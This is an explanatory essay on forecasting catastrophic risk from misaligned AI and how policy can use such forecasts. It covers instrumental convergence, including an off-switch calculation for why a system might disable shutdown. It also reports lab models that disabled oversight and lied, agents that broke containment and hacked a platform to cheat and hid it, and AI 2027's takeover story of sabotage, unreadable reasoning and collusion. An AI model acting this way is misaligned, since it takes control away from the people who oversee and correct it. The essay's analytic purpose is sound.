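# Forecasting catastrophe from misaligned AI and making policy on the forecasts

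## What misaligned AI could do and why forecasts of it matter

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers, including people who build the most capable systems, think a misaligned system could one day escape human control and kill everyone, or leave people alive but with no say over their future. Others find this implausible. Because there are no past cases to count, governments deciding on research budgets, licences or treaties must work from forecasts, which are probabilities that people assign to an outcome occurring by a stated date. The main difficulties are making these forecasts good enough to act on and knowing what to do with one that is only moderately good.

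### How a system comes to have the wrong aims

A system has an "aim", as the word is used here, if it keeps steering towards some outcome when its circumstances change, whether or not it is conscious.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, getting around the level as skillfully as before. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the agent had learned.

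Specialists call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the training signal is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In goal misspecification, the signal itself is flawed because developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

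### Why a capable system might resist correction

The coin agent is harmless because it can only walk to the wrong place. The worry about more capable systems rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources, keeps running and stays free of outside interference, so a system that pursues its goal strongly enough will probably seek all three.

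Simple arithmetic shows why a system might disable its off switch. Suppose it ranks plans by how much of some outcome they produce on average, and a plan produces an amount V if it runs to the end and nothing if the operators stop it first. If the operators will stop it with probability q, carrying on as normal produces (1 − q)V on average. If disabling the off switch first reduces the outcome by c, that plan produces V − c, so it ranks higher whenever qV is greater than c. This is true whether V measures coins, profits or proofs of theorems, and it doesn't require the system to hate people or have a survival instinct. The system has a similar reason to acquire money and computing power, which raise the V it can reach, and to conceal what it is doing if discovery would lead the operators to step in. Because q is highest when operators have noticed that the system's aims are wrong, the system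 has the most reason to disable the switch when they most need it to work.

The argument holds only if the system ranks plans by their longer-run results, represents the fact that people can stop it, and has a way to prevent them that doesn't set back its aims more than being stopped would. It doesn't apply to a system whose aims end with its current reply, or to one that loses nothing, by its own ranking, when people switch it off. Safeguards make it harder for the system to prevent people from stopping it, and Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safeguards might keep even an unaligned system under control. Bengio and colleagues report that most experts who doubt the danger reject one of these premises, arguing either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time.

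Until recently the evidence came from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The instruction did much to prompt this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of ability than of inclination. An incident in the summer of 2026 is harder to dismiss. In the interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed what they were doing. The agents broke in to get a better result on a test, which is the pattern the thesis predicts, though the incident was far from a catastrophe. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's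 resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI and its chief rival, Anthropic, announced similar break-outs about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

### Misuse, and degrees of disaster

In misuse, a person has the harmful aim and the AI system does what that person asks. Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users who tried to get Claude, the company's model, to help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Screening users and refusing requests are sensible defences against misuse, but they do little about misalignment, where everyone using the system may mean well. The categories overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. But a forecast of "deaths caused by AI" that combines the two is of very little help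 to a government deciding which defences to fund.

The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Many other definitions are in use, and the choice of definition changes the forecasts. Survivors of a global catastrophe can rebuild and change the rules, whereas humanity cannot recover from an existential one. An existential catastrophe need not begin with mass death, since the definition includes a case where eight billion people are alive but have permanently lost the power to decide anything important.

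### Probability, base rates and the Brier score

A 10% probability for an event that can happen only once expresses a degree of belief. The forecaster's record on other questions provides a check on it. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if about one in ten of the events they gave that probability happened.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. An insurer, for example, prices fire cover from the share of houses that burn in a year. No AI takeover has happened so far, but this offers little reassurance, because the same was true of every kind of event before its first occurrence.

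Calibration alone is a weak test. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for making that distinction. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

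If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe. For rare events, though, the second term is tiny. Saying 1% when the truth is 10% adds an average penalty of only 0.0081 per question, although the difference matters enormously for policy. On ten independent questions like this, there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said 1% scores better than one who correctly said 10%, so it takes a great many questions to judge forecasters on rare disasters.

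### Why the date and the form matter as much as the size

A 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century could mean that nearly all the danger falls before 2030 or that nearly all of it falls after 2080. The right policies for those two cases have little in common. They also depend on whether the danger builds up through visible, survivable failures or arrives in one step.

| Measure | Danger 2 years off | Danger 25 years off | If it comes suddenly |
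|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pay people already in the field to test and monitor existing systems | Train new researchers, fund basic theory, let rival approaches fail | Favour methods that researchers can check beforehand, as no run of small failures will correct them |
| Licensing | Use powers already in law and crude thresholds such as computing power | Build expert staff and reporting duties, and write detailed rules later | Set limits well below the level that worries experts |
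| Treaties | Seek a quick understanding among the few states and firms with the largest data centres | Negotiate a full treaty with inspections | Get inspections running early, since no accident will rally the signatories |
| Emergency plans | Settle now who may order a shutdown, and rehearse it | Keep a short plan and revise it every few years | Respond to precursors, because a response to the event itself comes too late |

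The two-year column has few options mostly because institutions are slow. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and a doctoral student who starts today will not finish in two. A government that accepted the two-year date would have to rely on the laws, officials and researchers it already has. If it expected to have 25 years instead, it would be foolish to fix today's technical thresholds in statute.

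How suddenly the danger arrives may matter even more than when it arrives. If it is near but gradual, policymakers can respond to incidents and tighten the rules as they get worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control takes this approach, proposing five severity levels for incidents so that policymakers know when to intervene. Such a scale helps if incidents worsen gradually. A distant but sudden danger would give officials 24 quiet years in which every warning looked mistaken, then no time to respond. This is arguably the harder case to govern, although the later date sounds more comfortable.

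### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench a measure that does not work or does harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

The timing of their own assessment illustrates the problem. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, though they saw early signs. By loss of control they meant one that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost, so the OpenAI break-out that summer does not refute them. But the assessment covered systems that newer ones were already replacing. When the project's leaders issued an interim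 update to the previous edition, they had already written, in Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the field moves too fast for a single annual report.

Uuk and colleagues give the most careful account of how thin the evidence is. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, in systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the authors scored each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They graded the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which they say describes its quality and direction and is not a probability. Six of the eight properties got the same grade. The evidence on autonomous replication was mixed,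 and the evidence on situational awareness (a system's grasp of what it is and whether it is being tested) was on balance negative. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

They add that this last gap may never close for the most dangerous abilities. No responsible laboratory would let a system copy itself across the internet to find out whether it can. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a clean test result is now weaker evidence of safety than it was. Good evidence about the worst outcomes may therefore not arrive until they happen.

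If no feasible test could confirm a danger, perhaps none could rule it out either, and a regulator who relied on this reasoning alone would never have grounds to relax. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better evaluation, and advise against both dismissal and short-term alarm. That advice is reasonable for a danger 25 years away but much less useful for one two years away, which is another reason to forecast when the danger might arrive.

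### From Turing to September 2026

People have worried about misaligned AI since the early days of computing. Bengio and colleagues name Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good among the first to raise the concern. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. He also made a testable forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

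In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement carried authority but contained almost nothing a forecaster needs, because it gave no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who believed in a 1% risk over a century could sign it, and so could someone who believed in a 50% risk within five years. Political attention followed for a while, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England that November. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

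On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two senior colleagues in support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years.

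Two days after Coxon's post, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The OpenAI Foundation, which has appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee, says he ran alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since tested frontier models for the US government.

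Critics replied that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours incumbents. The charge fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained instead that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The statements vary in quality as forecasts. Coxon's "could" has no number attached, so no outcome can count against it. Hubinger's figure has a number and a deadline, so it can be scored in 2036 if the event it describes has not happened. Christiano gave no number either, but he had long expected AI to transform the world gradually, so his warning about the very near term is more informative than one from a habitual pessimist. All four had worked inside the leading companies, so they have information outsiders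 lack, but they are also a self-selected group.

The weekend after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for the companies to improve their best models more slowly, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Martin sees a prisoner's dilemma in what followed, because no company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

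## Defining the outcome to be forecast

The warnings of September 2026 concern different events, though they sound alike. Coxon warned of extinction, and Christiano of a loss of control that might kill nobody. Formal definitions vary even more, from human extinction to an incident that seriously injures 51 people. A probability for one of these outcomes is a poor guide to the others, so anyone who hears a figure for "the risk from AI" needs to know which event it refers to.

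AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses one of the broadest wordings, given in its *FAQ* on the survey as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, has used several thresholds. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's Karger describes asking separately about extinction and about the death of a tenth of humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, added a test for the collapse of civilisation, and FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a much smaller "major harm event". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports a Delphi study, in which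 experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. California set a legal threshold in SB 53, a 2025 act on developers of the most powerful models, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

| Definition | Harm that counts | Deadline | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, survey question | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 100 years in one version, none in the others | Advanced AI causes it |
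| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | AI directly causes it |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, existential catastrophe | Extinction, or at least a million years with world output below $1 trillion a year (2022 dollars) or population below 1 million | 2100 for extinction or the start of the collapse | AI causes it |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2030 | The harm comes from one of 24 kinds of AI risk |
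| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | AI drives the event |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of over 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | None | A frontier model materially contributes, by one of three routes |

### Severity

FRI counts 50 deaths as a major harm event for its panel, but it has also used a threshold of a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times as many deaths. Forecasters have plenty of past events to draw on for the lower threshold, because industrial accidents and air crashes kill 50 people at a time in most years. They have almost none for the higher one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on FRI's 2022 tournament, says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The Second World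 War killed about 3% of humanity in six years. Forecasters who want a solid base rate therefore have to choose an event that few people would call a catastrophe.

Events can meet the lower thresholds through either deaths or financial damage. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives an implied value per life of $100,000 in the Delphi study, $20 million in SB 53 and $2 billion on FRI's panel. US regulators value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million, so only SB 53 is near ordinary practice. Events will usually qualify through whichever condition is easier to reach. Most of the "catastrophes" in the Delphi study are probably financial losses with far fewer than a million deaths, while events will probably reach the FRI panel's threshold of 50 deaths long before its threshold of $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that experts may have concentrated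 on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in, which they treated as equivalent to a million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million.

It also matters whether a definition adds separate harms together. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion even if AI got no worse. SB 53 excludes such totals by requiring a single incident. FRI's five-year window misses slow disasters. If AI killed an extra 1% of humanity every year for 30 years, about a quarter of people would die, but no five-year period would reach the 10% threshold. FRI left climate change out of its tournament for this reason. Its wording also leaves unclear whether the 10% includes the nearly 4% of people who die from ordinary causes in any five years.

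SB 53 gives precise numbers, but its definition is still hard to forecast against because it covers a *risk* of harm that must be "foreseeable and material" and attaches no probability to either word. Someone who puts the chance of such harm at 0.5% a year can't tell from the definition whether that risk qualifies. The numbers also changed during drafting; an earlier California Assembly analysis gives the threshold as 100 people.

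### Deadline

Forecasts with different deadlines need converting to the same period before they are compared. If a danger is spread evenly over 75 years, a 10% total chance is about 0.14% a year, or 0.7% over five years. So a forecaster who says 0.7% by 2030 and one who says 10% by 2100 may agree completely. But few people who worry about AI think the danger is spread evenly, and their forecasts can't be converted without asking them for probabilities by several dates.

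Rosenberg and colleagues brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The groups disagreed sharply about the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, but their median forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were within ten percentage points of each other. The wider set also included large falls in population and very low well-being. Because the researchers changed both the outcome and the deadline, the comparison can't show how much of the agreement came from the extra time.

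A forecasting question must also specify which event its deadline applies to. Suppose a system escapes control in 2034, nobody can recapture it, and the deaths come in 2041. A question about deaths by 2040 would resolve as "no", even though the last chance to prevent them passed in 2034. Governments need forecasts of the point of no return, which is much harder to observe than the deaths.

### How far AI must be the cause

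If a chemical plant explodes because an operator trusted a chatbot's bad advice and ignored an alarm, the chatbot "materially contributed" to the explosion, in the wording of SB 53. Whether it "directly caused" the explosion, as FRI's panel would require for a global catastrophe, is debatable. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini proposed a stricter test in a forecasting question titled *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which requires AI to be the primary cause, meaning legally or morally at fault. Under this test, if an AI system designs a bridge, no human reviews the design and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. A review by an engineer would change who is at fault, so deaths from the same collapse might not count.

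Carlini's question also counts deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault, if those cars become common, and sets its threshold in the thousands of deaths within three days. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or nearly 10,000 every three days. If AI drove every vehicle five times as safely as people do, about 2,000 people would still die every three days. The question would then resolve as "yes" even though AI was saving nearly a million lives a year. Few questions about harm specify whether they mean gross or net harm, though they need to.

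The causal test becomes less useful as AI spreads. Some of FRI's panellists argued that AI is becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates of AI's share of the total risk. Under the loosest version of the test, almost any modern disaster already counts as "computer-related", a category too broad to be informative.

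### Whether misuse counts

SB 53 covers three routes to harm. A frontier model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. Help with weapons is mostly misuse and evasion is close to misalignment, while unsupervised crime could be either, depending on whether a person intended it. The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths from a lawful military operation would not count even if the model played a large part in them. A single definition makes sense in legislation because the same companies must manage every route, but a forecaster who wants to know about misalignment needs separate numbers.

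Different kinds of AI risk are also hard to separate. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misalignment also has its own category. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both of the first two categories, so readers can't add the estimates up. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The researchers warn against this inference because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

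For their thousand-year question, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote outcomes that could not overlap, with separate entries for extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse. The probabilities can therefore be added together, but each forecaster must decide which category an ambiguous event belongs in. A narrower label such as "malfunction", the word in Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, rules out most misuse, but it can be unclear what counts as a malfunction. The coin-seeking agent described earlier did exactly what its training had rewarded, and people could disagree about whether it malfunctioned.

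### Disempowerment without deaths

The hardest outcome to resolve is one in which humanity permanently loses power but nobody dies. Statisticians can count deaths and measure economic output, but no agency publishes a measure of how much control humans have. Even with such a measure, an observer could confirm only that the loss had continued so far, because people who had lacked control for 80 years might still regain it later.

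Consent also makes the outcome harder to define. If a country's ministers accept every recommendation of an AI adviser, they may have kept their power and be using it wisely, or they may be unable to refuse. The two cases look the same until somebody tries to refuse. And if misaligned systems did hold power, they might control the records and institutions that people would use to find out.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Part of that gap may come from the wording, which can cover humans willingly handing decisions to AI that serves them well, or gradually making themselves artificial. The researchers noted that not every participant would regard the event as bad.

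FRI's team defined the outcome in its main question by world output and population, which anyone can measure. The team first wanted something closer to the philosophical idea of a lost future, but could not find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Its advisers from the worried camp thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. One critic estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expect. The critic thinks a takeover would more likely come with a booming economy, and that the new rulers would probably keep some humans alive. A civilisation run entirely by machines could increase world output a thousandfold from its 2022 level of about $100 trillion, keep humans as powerless pets, and never come near FRI's threshold for collapse. Because a collapse must last a million years to count, nobody will ever confirm one,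 though a recovery could rule one out.

Even for an ordinary event, a clear rule can exclude relevant cases. FRI's panel forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would call that a government restriction on AI, but it didn't count under the rule because the models had already been released.

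The best available way to forecast disempowerment is probably to forecast parts of it that people can check. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the operators of the ten largest data centres will fail to shut them down within an hour in a public drill on a given date. Such a failure would be neither permanent nor catastrophic, and a cunning AI system might cooperate with drills. But people could check the forecast while there is still time to act on the result.

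### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so differences in the answers beyond chance come from the wording. In its 2023 survey, nearly everyone saw one of three versions of the question on extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10% for the version about humans failing to control advanced AI and 5% for the other two. The first median should be no higher than the others, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

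The doubling exaggerates the shift, however. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents answer differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the main report on the survey, found that the share of respondents who put outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The question with a 100-year limit had the same median as the general question, which had no limit. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

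Wording has a far larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke.

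Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would replace people, although the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, contrary to those instructions.

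The format of the question affects the forecast even when the definition of the outcome is fixed. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years. When the researchers named years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. They averaged the two because they had no evidence that either was more accurate. A reader who sees only the combined forecast of 2047 can't tell that the choice of format could have moved it by most of a decade in either direction.

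### When a share of votes became a probability

A forecast can easily change meaning between the questionnaire and the headline. In 2025 FRI mistakenly reported an expected share of votes as a probability. Its expert panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Because such descriptions are hard to resolve, FRI planned to have the panel vote at the end of 2030 on which scenario had occurred, and asked members what percentage of panellists would choose each one. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and FRI reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

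A reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of colleagues will vote "rapid". That panellist should answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. This panellist should also answer 23%, so the answers alone can't distinguish the two beliefs. The vote was also about which scenario came *closest* to reality, so "rapid" could win even if AI had cured no cancers.

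FRI accepted the criticism and in November 2025 corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI's 2026 forecasts of global catastrophe are conditional on slow or rapid progress, and the forecast risk by 2100 is about five times as high under rapid progress. To get one overall figure, an analyst would weight each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario. The 23% can't be used as a weight because it is an expected share of panellists, not the probability of rapid progress.

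The institute's later *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* handles this better. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, over half of the panel would agree that AGI, under a written definition, exists. Each answer is a real probability of a checkable event, though the outcome still depends on who is on the panel by then and what they believe.

### The policy a forecast assumes

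Saeri and colleagues asked experts for each estimate under two policy assumptions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% under the first assumption and about 12% under the second, so a reader who didn't know which one the experts had used could be wrong by nearly a factor of two. Even these estimates are loosely defined, because the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence and accept that experts may have imagined different measures.

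Most studies don't specify which policies to assume, so forecasters include their own guesses about how governments will respond. Six of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Some members of FRI's 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. Such a low forecast is not a reason for officials to do less, since it is low partly because the forecaster expects them to act.

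Publishing a forecast can make it wrong by changing policy. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% under present policy and 4% under a strict licensing law, and the government will pass the law if the published forecast is 10% or higher. No published forecast can then be right, because any figure of 10% or more lowers the chance to 4% and any smaller figure leaves it at 20%. If the government responds more gradually, an accurate forecast may be possible. For instance, if the chance of the law passing is five times the forecast, publishing 11% makes the chance of catastrophe about 11%. But that number is as much a prediction about politicians as about AI. And if a 20% warning works, the forecasters look like alarmists because the public sees a warning followed by no disaster.

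Forecasters can give separate probabilities of catastrophe for each policy, such as 20% if present policy continues and 4% if a proposed law passes. Publishing these forecasts may change which policy the country adopts, but it doesn't make either number wrong. The two forecasts also help officials choose between the policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such choices, because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance alone about whether any particular action would change it. Forecasters could be asked, for example, "If Congress passes no new law on frontier AI before July 2027, will an AI system acting against its developers' and users' intentions directly cause more than a million deaths in any 12 months before 2036?" They would then answer the same question on the assumption that Congress does pass the law.

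Conditional forecasts can mislead if governments act only when they are frightened. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove alarming or reassuring. A law would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 20% to 10% if AI is alarming and from 1% to 0.5% if it is reassuring, but Congress passes it only in the alarming case. An accurate forecaster would report a 10% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 1% if it doesn't, and a careless reader would conclude that the law makes catastrophe ten times more likely. To estimate the law's effect, forecasters have to compare passing it with not passing it in the same circumstances, for example by supposing that a coin toss decides the vote.

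## Describing how a catastrophe could unfold

A definition of catastrophe specifies what would count as one but not how it would happen. After Coxon's warning in September 2026, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained to the public that a rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and then make weapons or attack infrastructure. This account lists abilities without dates or human decisions, so readers who doubt the conclusion can't identify which part they disagree with, and officials don't know what to look out for.

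A scenario lays out the events leading to a catastrophe in order. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits each danger into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then maps the steps between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Writing down the steps makes it easier to see that screening users can help only before the release and vaccines mostly after it. People can also put a date on a specific step, such as "AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company", argue about it and check whether it has happened, which they can't do with a general claim like "AI could kill us all".

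The main accounts disagree about how quickly humans would lose control, and about whether any AI system has to turn against them at all.

### A sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, give the starkest account in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose what AI systems will aim for, because they grow the systems through training instead of designing them part by part. They think a system far more capable than people would probably have aims with no place for humans, and would take the energy and materials that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain that humanity would lose than they are about how it would happen. They compare humanity to a chess novice who can predict losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict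 a single move. The book includes a story about an escaped AI only as an illustration.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a dated story full of numbers, written so that people could later check who had been right. An argument that predicts only the final outcome is hard to test before that outcome arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. They and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind.

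OpenBrain trains its systems to be good at AI research above all, and uses each one to build the next. The scenario expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. In March the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times as fast because experiments still take computing power and each extra programmer adds less. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast.

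In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody can check what goals the AI systems have. Training rewards success at hard tasks, but it rewards honesty only where a checker can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. By September 2027 the newest system, Agent-4, pursues research success and influence and treats its written rules as a nuisance. It reasons in long strings of numbers that neither humans nor the older model supervising it can read. AI 2027 acknowledges that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and its story more optimistic, if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in English that mostly reflected their actual thinking.

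OpenBrain gets warnings about Agent-4. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research. Noise should hurt the performance of a system that is doing its best, so the improvement suggests that the noise disrupted sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect signs that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Either result could be a false alarm. A whistleblower leaks the findings, and in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

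Agent-5 takes power slowly and mostly legally. It could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so by the earlier off-switch calculation it does better to wait. It makes itself indispensable to officials by giving them excellent advice. By the end of 2028, the factories it manages are building a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems make a deal without their owners' knowledge and are replaced by a joint successor, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030 that kill almost everyone.

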